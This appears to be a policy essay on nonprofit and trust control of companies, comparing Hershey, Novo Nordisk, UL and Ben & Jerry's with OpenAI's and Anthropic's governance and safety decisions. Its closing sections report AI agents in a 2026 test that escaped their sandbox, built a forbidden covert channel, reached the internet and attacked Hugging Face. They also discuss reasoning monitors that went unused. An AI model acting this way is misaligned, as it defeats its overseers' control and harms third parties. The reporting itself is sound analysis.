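Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, compared these price movements with those predicted from the wider market. They estimated that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust, which held a 31 percent stake. They treat the loss as a measure of how inefficient the trust's control was. Hansmann and Thomsen object that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the proposed sale.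 The estimate could still be right, because a well-run company can be worth more to a rival. But some of the extra value might have come from closing Hershey's local plants, in which case part of the shareholders' gain would have come at the workers' expense.

The outcome helped the town and hurt the school and the outside shareholders. The school could afford the loss better than most charities, since it had about $5 billion for some 1,200 pupils. The case is hard to classify as either mission drift or its opposite. The trust's purpose was to support the school, and the trustees had a sensible reason to sell, but an elected official overruled them for the sake of people who could vote for him.

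Attorneys general also pressed OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. Judging by the Hershey case, they can be effective even against a controlling owner, at least when the people who would be harmed are local and angry.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk. It had usually let the board run the company. Then sales of the weight-loss drug Wegovy disappointed, the American company Eli Lilly pulled ahead, and Novo's share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave. His successor announced about 9,000 job cuts in September.

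The foundation also wanted to replace much of the board, while the board preferred a slower renewal. On October 21 the chairman and six other independent directors said they would step down. The foundation held 77 percent of the votes, enough to decide the election by itself, and shareholders elected its candidates on November 14. The foundation's own chairman, a former chief executive of Novo, took charge of the board.

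So a nonprofit that has kept quiet for years can take over a board in less than a month, which shows that such control does not exist only on paper. But the foundation used its power to restore profits. Eldar and Ørberg say the earlier change of chief executive was "not driven by social purpose" but by the risk to the income that pays for the foundation's grants. The conflict was about how quickly to change the company's leadership, and it harmed the employees who lost their jobs and the ousted directors. The foundation's commercial and charitable goals were aligned, since research grants and patients both depend on a company that can compete.

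A better test of safety came in 2017, when Novo paid about $58 million to settle US government allegations over its diabetes drug Victoza. Regulators had required the company to warn doctors of a possible risk of a rare cancer. The Justice Department said that some sales staff had led doctors to believe the warning was unimportant. The settlement caused far less upheaval than there was in 2025, but the contrast may not mean much, because the payment was small for Novo and the allegations concerned one drug in one country. If the allegations were accurate, though, foundation ownership did not stop sales staff from playing down a risk to patients. The multitask model would predict this behavior from people whose employer rewards sales.

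### Underwriters Laboratories goes public

Of these cases, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has the mission most like an AI lab's safety mission, because its business is safety. It began testing electrical equipment for fire hazards in Chicago in 1894, and its mark appears on products such as toasters and batteries. A nonprofit did the testing for more than a century, until UL moved that work into a for-profit company in 2012. That company, now called UL Solutions, listed its shares in New York in April 2024.

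The seller, a nonprofit called UL Standards & Engagement, raised about $950 million in the initial sale. It kept shares that carry ten votes each, which gave it more than 90 percent of the votes. It could therefore sell part of its stake without giving up control, much as Bracy suggests the OpenAI Foundation could do.

Manufacturers pay UL Solutions to test their products, and they can go to rival laboratories. A tester may lose customers if it fails too many products. Passing dangerous products may also lose it the trust that makes its mark worth buying, but probably much later, and consumers would be harmed in the meantime. The nonprofit oversees the writing of UL's standards, so UL Solutions can't simply rewrite them, but it can still decide how hard to look for faults.

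No public dispute has yet shown whether UL would put returns or safety first. UL already depended on manufacturers' fees when it was wholly nonprofit, so the listing changed less than it might seem to have. Its new shareholders may want faster growth, but they can't replace the board without the nonprofit's consent. Researchers could check whether safety work has changed by comparing recall rates for products UL approved before and after 2024, and doing the same for rival laboratories. Many products last for years before they fail, so even a careful comparison would show little yet.

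If UL keeps its standards high, that will be good evidence that a nonprofit can control a publicly traded safety business. It will be weaker evidence about AI labs, because UL's customers buy safety testing and certification, while an AI lab's customers mostly want a capable model.

### Ben & Jerry's against its owner

When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in place to protect the brand and its social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), which uses the case as a warning about AI labs, describes the terms. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them. But Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

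The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In one of them, in 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. This account comes from the board's own lawsuit, and Unilever might tell it differently. If it is accurate, the mission seems to have won, because the board made its owner accept a cost to benefit people outside the company.

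In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company's Israeli licensee said Israeli law barred him from refusing to sell there, so Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The board sued but could not reverse the deal.

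Further lawsuits followed. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December Ben & Jerry's adopted term limits that forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and most of the other independent directors also left. One of the lawsuits was still going on in May 2026.

Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" because, in their view, the board hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what it wanted. The board's failure is hard to dispute, since the ice cream is still on sale. The harm to investors is less certain, because although Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 over its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one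 of the disputes.

They argue that the boycott lay outside the mission, which had concerned things like sustainable farming and which the company's articles called "nonpartisan". The same articles also speak of eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the board had some support in the text. When a mission is this vague, as "benefiting humanity" also is, it is hard to tell whether a guardian is being faithful to it or pursuing a private cause.

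Unilever won because it controlled nearly everything except the decision itself. Its chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel to the board's announcement, against the board's wishes. The long notice period gave Unilever time to find a way around the decision. A safety board that can block an AI model's release would be in a similar position if the company's managers still controlled the model, the staff and public statements. The board would be harder to bypass if nobody could release the model without its signature.

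### Foundations that never had to choose

None of these four cases shows a nonprofit giving up a large sum to protect strangers from physical harm. That could mean nonprofits won't do it, or that they seldom have to. Selling beer or hearing aids rarely forces a foundation to choose between its purpose and its income. Fried and Reiter consider the missions of the Hershey and Novo Nordisk owners so well aligned with investors' interests that a severe conflict can't arise. The abandoned Hershey sale shows that this view is a little too strong, but it is probably right about most ordinary years.

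Suppose nine foundations in ten never face a binding conflict between money and mission, and half of the rest choose money. Then 95 percent of all foundations will have an unblemished record, even though a foundation that faces such a conflict has only an even chance of keeping to its mission. An observer who counted only the faithful foundations would badly misjudge what a foundation would do in a conflict.

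The way researchers find these companies adds to the problem. Thomsen and colleagues started with companies that foundations controlled in 2003. Their sample would therefore omit any foundation that had already sold its company, though the sale might have been its most revealing decision. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust sold the drug company it had once owned outright and became a large investor in other assets. The sale was arguably good for medical research, which was the trust's purpose, but the drug company lost its nonprofit owner.

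Founders also choose which companies to give away. Someone who expects constant fights between profit and purpose may sell instead, or never take outside investors. Schröder and Thomsen accept that the choice isn't random and depends on hard-to-measure things such as a company's culture. The Danish savings banks are a useful comparison partly because their foundations were created by law rather than by a founder who thought the arrangement would suit the business. Their record is much worse.

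AI labs seem likely to face binding conflicts more often than breweries do, because they need outside capital and a rival can overtake them within months. A Danish foundation can wait out a bad decade if its company has little debt, but a lab that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing has much less time, regardless of who appoints its board.

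## What the governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was a loose version of the ban on distributing profits that Glaeser and Shleifer modeled. The company also warned investors in its operating agreement that its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit."

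The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. In other decisions, Delaware law requires directors to balance the mission against investors' interests, so the mission's priority depends on which decisions count as safety or security decisions.

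The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit, contains most of the public terms. California could negotiate because its attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

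OpenAI's earlier tax returns described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its return for 2024 dropped both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The change has limited legal significance because the memorandum keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax return can't amend, and Delaware's summary of that mission still includes "safe development". But the new wording shows how OpenAI's leaders now prefer to describe the organization, and both of the phrases they dropped had favored safety over returns.

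### What counts as a safety decision

Clause 8 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", when they decide safety and security issues. The same rule binds the members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would cost $10 billion would violate the company's certificate of incorporation, although the same vote could be lawful under a rule that let directors balance the mission against other interests.

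But the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security". A model that might help someone make a pathogen surely falls under the rule. Military contracts and chatbots that lonely users come to depend on are harder cases. A promise to buy $100 billion of computing wouldn't normally count as a safety decision, yet it could leave the company unable to afford a delay two years later. If managers call such a decision commercial, the directors can weigh investors' financial interests, and the memorandum names nobody to settle disputes over the label.

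Two other documents might settle some of this. The first is the resolution that gives the committee its authority, which the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it, about overseeing "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The second is a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. OpenAI had to send that contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't reproduce it.

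An undecided committee holds a risky model back if release requires its approval, but lets the model out if it can only halt releases. The phrase "approval right" suggests the stricter arrangement. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes something closer to the looser one, in which an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

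OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model that has passed every risk threshold. This partly protects against commercial pressure shifting from the release decision to the risk estimates, because the committee doesn't have to accept the estimates, though it has to know enough to doubt them. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings and must receive whatever safety information the board receives. If managers keep a worrying test result from the board, that clause doesn't entitle the chair to it either. OpenAI's nonprofit can demand reasonable access to the company's research and staff, but it would have to know what to ask for.

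A duty to consider only the mission doesn't always favor caution. A director could honestly believe that an early release would benefit humanity by speeding up medical research or drawing customers away from a less careful rival. Directors might also consider financial gain for its benefit to humanity. If a release added $10 billion to the company's value, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake would gain $2.6 billion, more than sixty times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. Directors can't count that gain as a stockholder's interest, but it is less clear that they must ignore what the Foundation's grants could do for humanity.

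### The Foundation's control and how it could end

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares. As long as the Foundation holds them, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the public-benefit purpose, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

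The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or a change of the company's mission. The attorney general could use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but has no veto and would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop the change.

The list of changes that need 21 days' notice doesn't mention the safety-first rule. But deleting the rule would contradict clause 8, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. The memorandum doesn't require notice when the Foundation changes the committee's members, and three new members could keep the committee from using the authority it has.

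Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so they largely supervise themselves, as the directors of Denmark's savings-bank foundations did. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The memorandum's remedy is annual training in directors' duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Most of the company's directors must also be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

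The attorneys general wanted a few people on the Foundation's board who don't also run the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was one, and OpenAI had a year to add another. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote there.

### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic's terms come from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, its certificate of incorporation and private agreements with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic was never a charity, and no attorney general negotiated its structure. Its terms now apply to a listed company. Anthropic amended its registration statement on November 2 with updated financial results, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began the next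 day (Anthropic, 2026). Existing stockholders sold about $2 billion of those shares, and Anthropic sold the rest.

Delaware law makes a balancing rule easy to satisfy. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest complies unless nobody of sound judgment would approve the decision, and owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives deploying an AI system as its example of a decision in which directors may weigh other considerations against stockholders' financial interests. The balancing rule therefore allows directors to put safety first in such a decision but doesn't require them to.

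The Trust's Class T share also lets it remove the four directors it elects. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an original plan in which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can offer advice and choose different directors.

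According to loops, the trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That example concerns handing over a model, not selling access to it, so the Trust might learn of an ordinary release only when the public does, unless its directors tell it sooner.

In late October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." That may be a little harsh, since the physicist, Christopher Stubbs, advises the government on national security. Still, if managers and safety testers disagreed about a technical risk, these trustees would probably have to rely on someone else's judgment.

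Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast the 50.1 percent of the general vote that their Class F share carries, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg. The Trust's share never expires, but the Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, KSL reports, which would slow any takeover attempt.

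The Trust's power over the board, intended as a safeguard against investors, makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need an independent nominating committee, which is a safeguard against a company's own managers. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained directors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

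The certificate in force before the listing didn't resolve the objection; loops found no provision in it for overriding the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent, so the power to override the Trust presumably came from the trust agreement, which was private in early October 2026. The certificate also mentioned a private voting agreement that might limit which directors the Trust could choose. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that the full details of the override were still not public.

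Anthropic's October filing added another group of voters, employees other than the founders, who receive Class E shares. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. The Trust was supposed to protect the mission from outside investors, but if Mowshowitz is right that these employees and the founders can together overrule the Trust, those investors matter less than the people who work at the company. Those people may care more about safety than a pension fund does, but many of them also have most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares.

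An override could affect the Trust even if no one used it. Trustees might decide not to replace a popular director because they expected to lose their powers if they did, and outsiders would see no conflict.

### A $10 billion release that the overseers think unsafe

Suppose each lab has a model whose release would earn $10 billion, and the people meant to guard the mission think it is too dangerous. For Anthropic, $10 billion is about seven and a half weeks of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Losing it would hurt, but Mowshowitz puts the company's funds at $131 billion, so Anthropic could afford either to release the model or to withhold it.

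| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The chief executive or a delegate | Unclear from the prospectus; probably managers, under the board |
| Who can halt the release | The Safety and Security Committee | A majority of the board |
| What they must consider | Only the mission | Investors, affected people and the public benefit |
| Who could undo the halt | Probably the Foundation's board, by changing the committee's members or powers | A later board majority |
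| Who can replace the directors | The Foundation | The Trust for four, the founders for three |
| Who can sue over an unsafe release | Two attorneys general; large stockholders | Large stockholders |

At OpenAI, the committee could stop the model the same day, and the company's managers would have to persuade either the committee or the Foundation to allow the release. At Anthropic, the trustees could only appeal to the four directors they had elected. If one of those four voted with the founders' three directors, the board would release the model by 4 votes to 3. The Trust could then replace that director, but perhaps not before the release.

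The two duties would also lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, a 0.5 percent risk of $1 trillion of harm is an expected harm of $5 billion, and avoiding it means giving up $10 billion. A board following a balancing rule would give up the money only if it weighted public harm more than twice as heavily as its investors' money. Anthropic's directors could lawfully choose a weight of 3 or 1, and the law doesn't require them to disclose which. At OpenAI, the $10 billion should not count in the decision.

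On paper, OpenAI has the stronger protection against this release. But most of the people who could remove that protection sit on both boards, and they are responsible for a Foundation whose wealth is almost all in OpenAI shares. Anthropic's trustees have less power but less to lose. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether overseers are more likely to fail because they lack authority or because they lack independence, and most of the foundations in the previous section had plenty of authority.

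Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to refer such a release to the board. A chief executive would be foolish to release a model over the board's known objections, so the danger is that the board never learns there was anything to object to.

### Who can take a lab to court

If OpenAI ignored its safety-first rule, most of the people at risk couldn't sue to enforce it, because the memorandum binds only its parties. California's attorney general could take a dispute to the state court in San Francisco, and Delaware's could act on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. California relied on what OpenAI told it when approving the restructuring and reserved all its rights, so it could have reason to revisit the restructuring if that information was false.

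Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued to enforce its promises, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. OpenAI won in May 2026, when a federal jury in California found that he had waited too long to sue and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI had kept its promises. It makes the attorneys general more important, because few other outsiders have even an arguable right to sue, and a donor who does can lose it by waiting.

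An attorney general has mixed motives too. The California Attorney General's memorandum notes that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. Its first clause commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, and moving them requires the same 21 days' notice as a change of control. This is not improper, since the attorney general represents Californians, but a state that wants a company to grow inside its borders has a conflict somewhat like that of the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from the offshore drilling it regulated. Pennsylvania's attorney general resisted a sale of Hershey that threatened local jobs. A safety halt at OpenAI might also threaten local jobs, and the same concern would then weigh against the halt.

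Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue if they think the directors have failed to balance the required interests. The stockholders must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,000 shares would be enough. Listing has therefore made it much cheaper to challenge the board, and a charity worried about AI could afford to do so. The suit would be hard to win, because the court would ask only whether an informed director with no conflict of interest could reasonably have made the directors' choice. People whom the company might harm cannot bring this kind of suit unless they own enough shares.

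Investors could also sue over too much caution. Their case would be weak at OpenAI, where the certificate forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. At Anthropic, they could at least argue that the board had given their interests no weight.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

Legal scholars disagree about how these structures are likely to fail. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies Hart and Zingales's argument to AI labs. As Fried and Reiter describe it, the note calls employees who are paid in shares "superstakeholders", predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission, and concludes that drift may be inevitable.

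An engineer with $5 million in shares loses $250,000 if a delay cuts the share price by 5 percent. A board can overrule that engineer, but it can't release a model, or make one safe, after several hundred engineers have left. Other critics whom Fried and Reiter cite expect the pressure to come from investors who supply money in stages, or from technology companies that are also partners. In each case the guardians keep their legal powers but don't use them because the company would lose too much.

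Employees can also leave because a lab is careless. Many joined partly to prevent a catastrophe, and Khan's health workers kept doing some unpaid work despite being offered a bonus for other work. But that bonus was tiny, and a share grant at a leading lab may be worth many times an employee's salary. The note's prediction seems more likely to hold as a lab's shares become more valuable and easier to sell, as Anthropic's do with a listing.

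Fried and Reiter think scholars have overlooked the danger that guardians will do too much, though they accept that guardians may also do too little. A company can tie its managers' pay to profit because it can measure profit, but nobody can measure "benefiting humanity" well enough to tie trustees' pay to it. At OpenAI, investors also can't dismiss the people who decide what "benefiting humanity" means. Such guardians could ruin the investors and damage the mission.

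Besides Ben & Jerry's, Fried and Reiter cite as evidence the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which nearly destroyed the company. Altman returned within days, most of the directors who had removed him left, and safety-minded researchers later departed to start possible competitors. If the directors were trying to make OpenAI more careful, they made it less so. Fried and Reiter approve of Anthropic's override because it lets investors remove guardians who behave like this, though they concede that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

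It isn't clear that the 2023 episode is a case of directors giving up money for the mission. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter say only that the directors acted "apparently at least in part" for the mission. If the review was right, the board mishandled replacing a chief executive it didn't trust, as ordinary boards sometimes do. Two failures also don't show how often guardians fail, especially since one of the boards had worked tolerably for twenty years.

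Fried and Reiter's comparison also treats the two kinds of error as more alike than they are. Halting a safe model loses money for investors who knew this could happen when they bought their shares, while releasing a dangerous one may harm people who never agreed to the risk. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. So their argument works better as advice to investors than as a case against guardians.

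They are more persuasive when they argue that guardians at one or two labs achieve little if rivals without guardians rush to take the business the cautious labs give up. A delay then prevents only part of the risk but costs investors just as much, as in the earlier example of a rival's release.

Both groups of critics could be right about the same lab, which might give way to its investors for years and then have one disastrous confrontation. The documents do more to prevent the confrontation than the gradual concessions. At Anthropic, founders and employees can apparently strip the Trust of its powers. At OpenAI, the committee's members serve under a board that shares most of its members with the company's own. There is no comparable provision for removing guardians who never object, apart from an attorney general's lawsuit or the Trust's own decision to replace its directors.

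Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement, should the company's structure keep it from selling shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. California would have to agree in writing before the memorandum could end. The state would then be deciding whether to weaken a safety rule because it was costing investors money.

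## What AI labs did when safety cost money

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can replace four of its directors, but these powers matter only if somebody uses them when doing so is expensive. The table lists ten decisions since 2023 that involved, or may have involved, binding conflicts. It describes most of the costs only vaguely because the companies rarely publish them.

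| Date and lab | Safer option | Cost | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, OpenAI | Remove a chief executive the board didn't trust (safety motive disputed) | Most employees threatened to leave | Nonprofit's board | Board gave way in five days |
| July 2025, OpenAI | Test a downloadable model for longer | Second delay to its launch | Sam Altman announced it | Released in August |
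| By May 2026, OpenAI | Delay two models | Not public | Safety and Security Committee | Company did not resist, according to the chair |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Keep a promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind | Possibly losing ground to rivals | Managers and board | Promise dropped |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Keep limits on military use | Contract worth up to $200 million, and other federal sales | Managers | Limits kept |
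| June–July 2026, OpenAI | Stop cybersecurity tests after warning signs | Slower testing | Staff | Tests went on, and models broke into another company |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Pause training | "Great cost and delays" | Apparently managers | Two-week pause; largest run restarted August 28 |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Hold back Astra until it was easier to monitor | Later launch | Apparently managers | Released September 3 |
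| September 2026, OpenAI | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch planned for October | OpenAI; committee's part unknown | Withheld |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Delay training the next model | At least six weeks | Dario Amodei announced it | Delayed to January |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. After five days, the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

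The independent review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, and the board's interim chief executive said that a specific disagreement about safety was not the reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts could all be true, because a board that can't trust what it hears about safety has a safety problem even if it doesn't object to any particular release.

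The episode also fits the *Harvard Law Review* note's prediction that employees paid in shares can defeat a mission guardian. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board, but they didn't need one because the staff could threaten to leave together. Money may not have been the employees' main reason, since the board had given them almost no explanation and many of them probably thought it was wrong. A future board could expect a similar revolt if it removed a popular chief executive over safety, but delaying one model would give employees much less reason to leave.

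### The delays that Kolter's committee requested

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, quotes this testimony in a review and calls it encouraging.

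The committee's reported delays are the best public evidence that a mission guardian at an AI lab has slowed a release, but they are hard to weigh because outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Delaying an unfinished product by a week would have cost very little. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they would accept anyway.

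In July 2025 Altman postponed, for the second time that summer, the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and run, because OpenAI wanted more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). A company can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so testing it for a few more weeks was unusually valuable. It is not publicly known whether this was one of Kolter's two delays.

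Kolter said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee would cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that damage people's mental health. That is a lot of work for a few part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money.

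Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so his critics may be reading too much into the remark. Still, the description is strange because a committee of the nonprofit can stop the company's releases.

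Most of the people who oversee OpenAI have other ties to it. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. A director who profits when OpenAI buys more chips has a personal reason to want it to grow quickly, though none of this shows that anyone voted against safety.

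The committee's new member, Paul Christiano, seems less likely to accept reassuring estimates. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, though he warned that these were rough statements of belief. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behavior they can verify.

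*OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as an apparent public relations move because it came during an uproar over safety and shortly before OpenAI's deadline. The timing does look convenient, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to embarrass it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week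 later.

OpenAI's decisions before the attack are the better test of its priorities. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised channel and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7.

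Stopping the tests would have caused delays, but no public evidence shows that anyone kept them running to save money. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who responded to the July crash did not know about the agents' channel or understand its significance. This is plausible. Madsen doubted that airline managers consciously trade safety for profit, and people at a busy lab can likewise overlook a warning without deciding that speed matters more.

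OpenAI had software that could flag dangerous plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but did not run it on these tests. The company concedes that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It estimates that this monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Leaving a test unmonitored therefore saves money, though that may not have been why OpenAI did so.

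OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review of the incident. It has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the harm, which came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to know about the tests and use its broader authority over safety.

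Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its safety-first rule over this and other incidents. The word "potentially" matters because the rule applies to directors, while staff seem to have made most of the decisions before the break-in. If the directors never heard about the warnings, OpenAI could have technically complied with the rule and still failed to put safety first.

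OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the May sighting and the June 27 advice. METR still called the investigation an "excellent precedent" because OpenAI had shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complain that OpenAI has not released the relevant logs. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

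### Pausing, restarting and releasing Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some training of models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. OpenAI was also cautious because it concluded on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might be able to attack many well-protected computer systems without human guidance, an ability its own rules class as "Critical".

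The slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading lab delaying a model because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Toner welcomed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several safety leaders had already left. If Freedman is right, the prospect of resignations encouraged caution in 2026, though a similar threat had defeated the board in 2023.

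OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its August 7 assessment. It had evidence that the new model behaved better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test based on the July incident, the previous model tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

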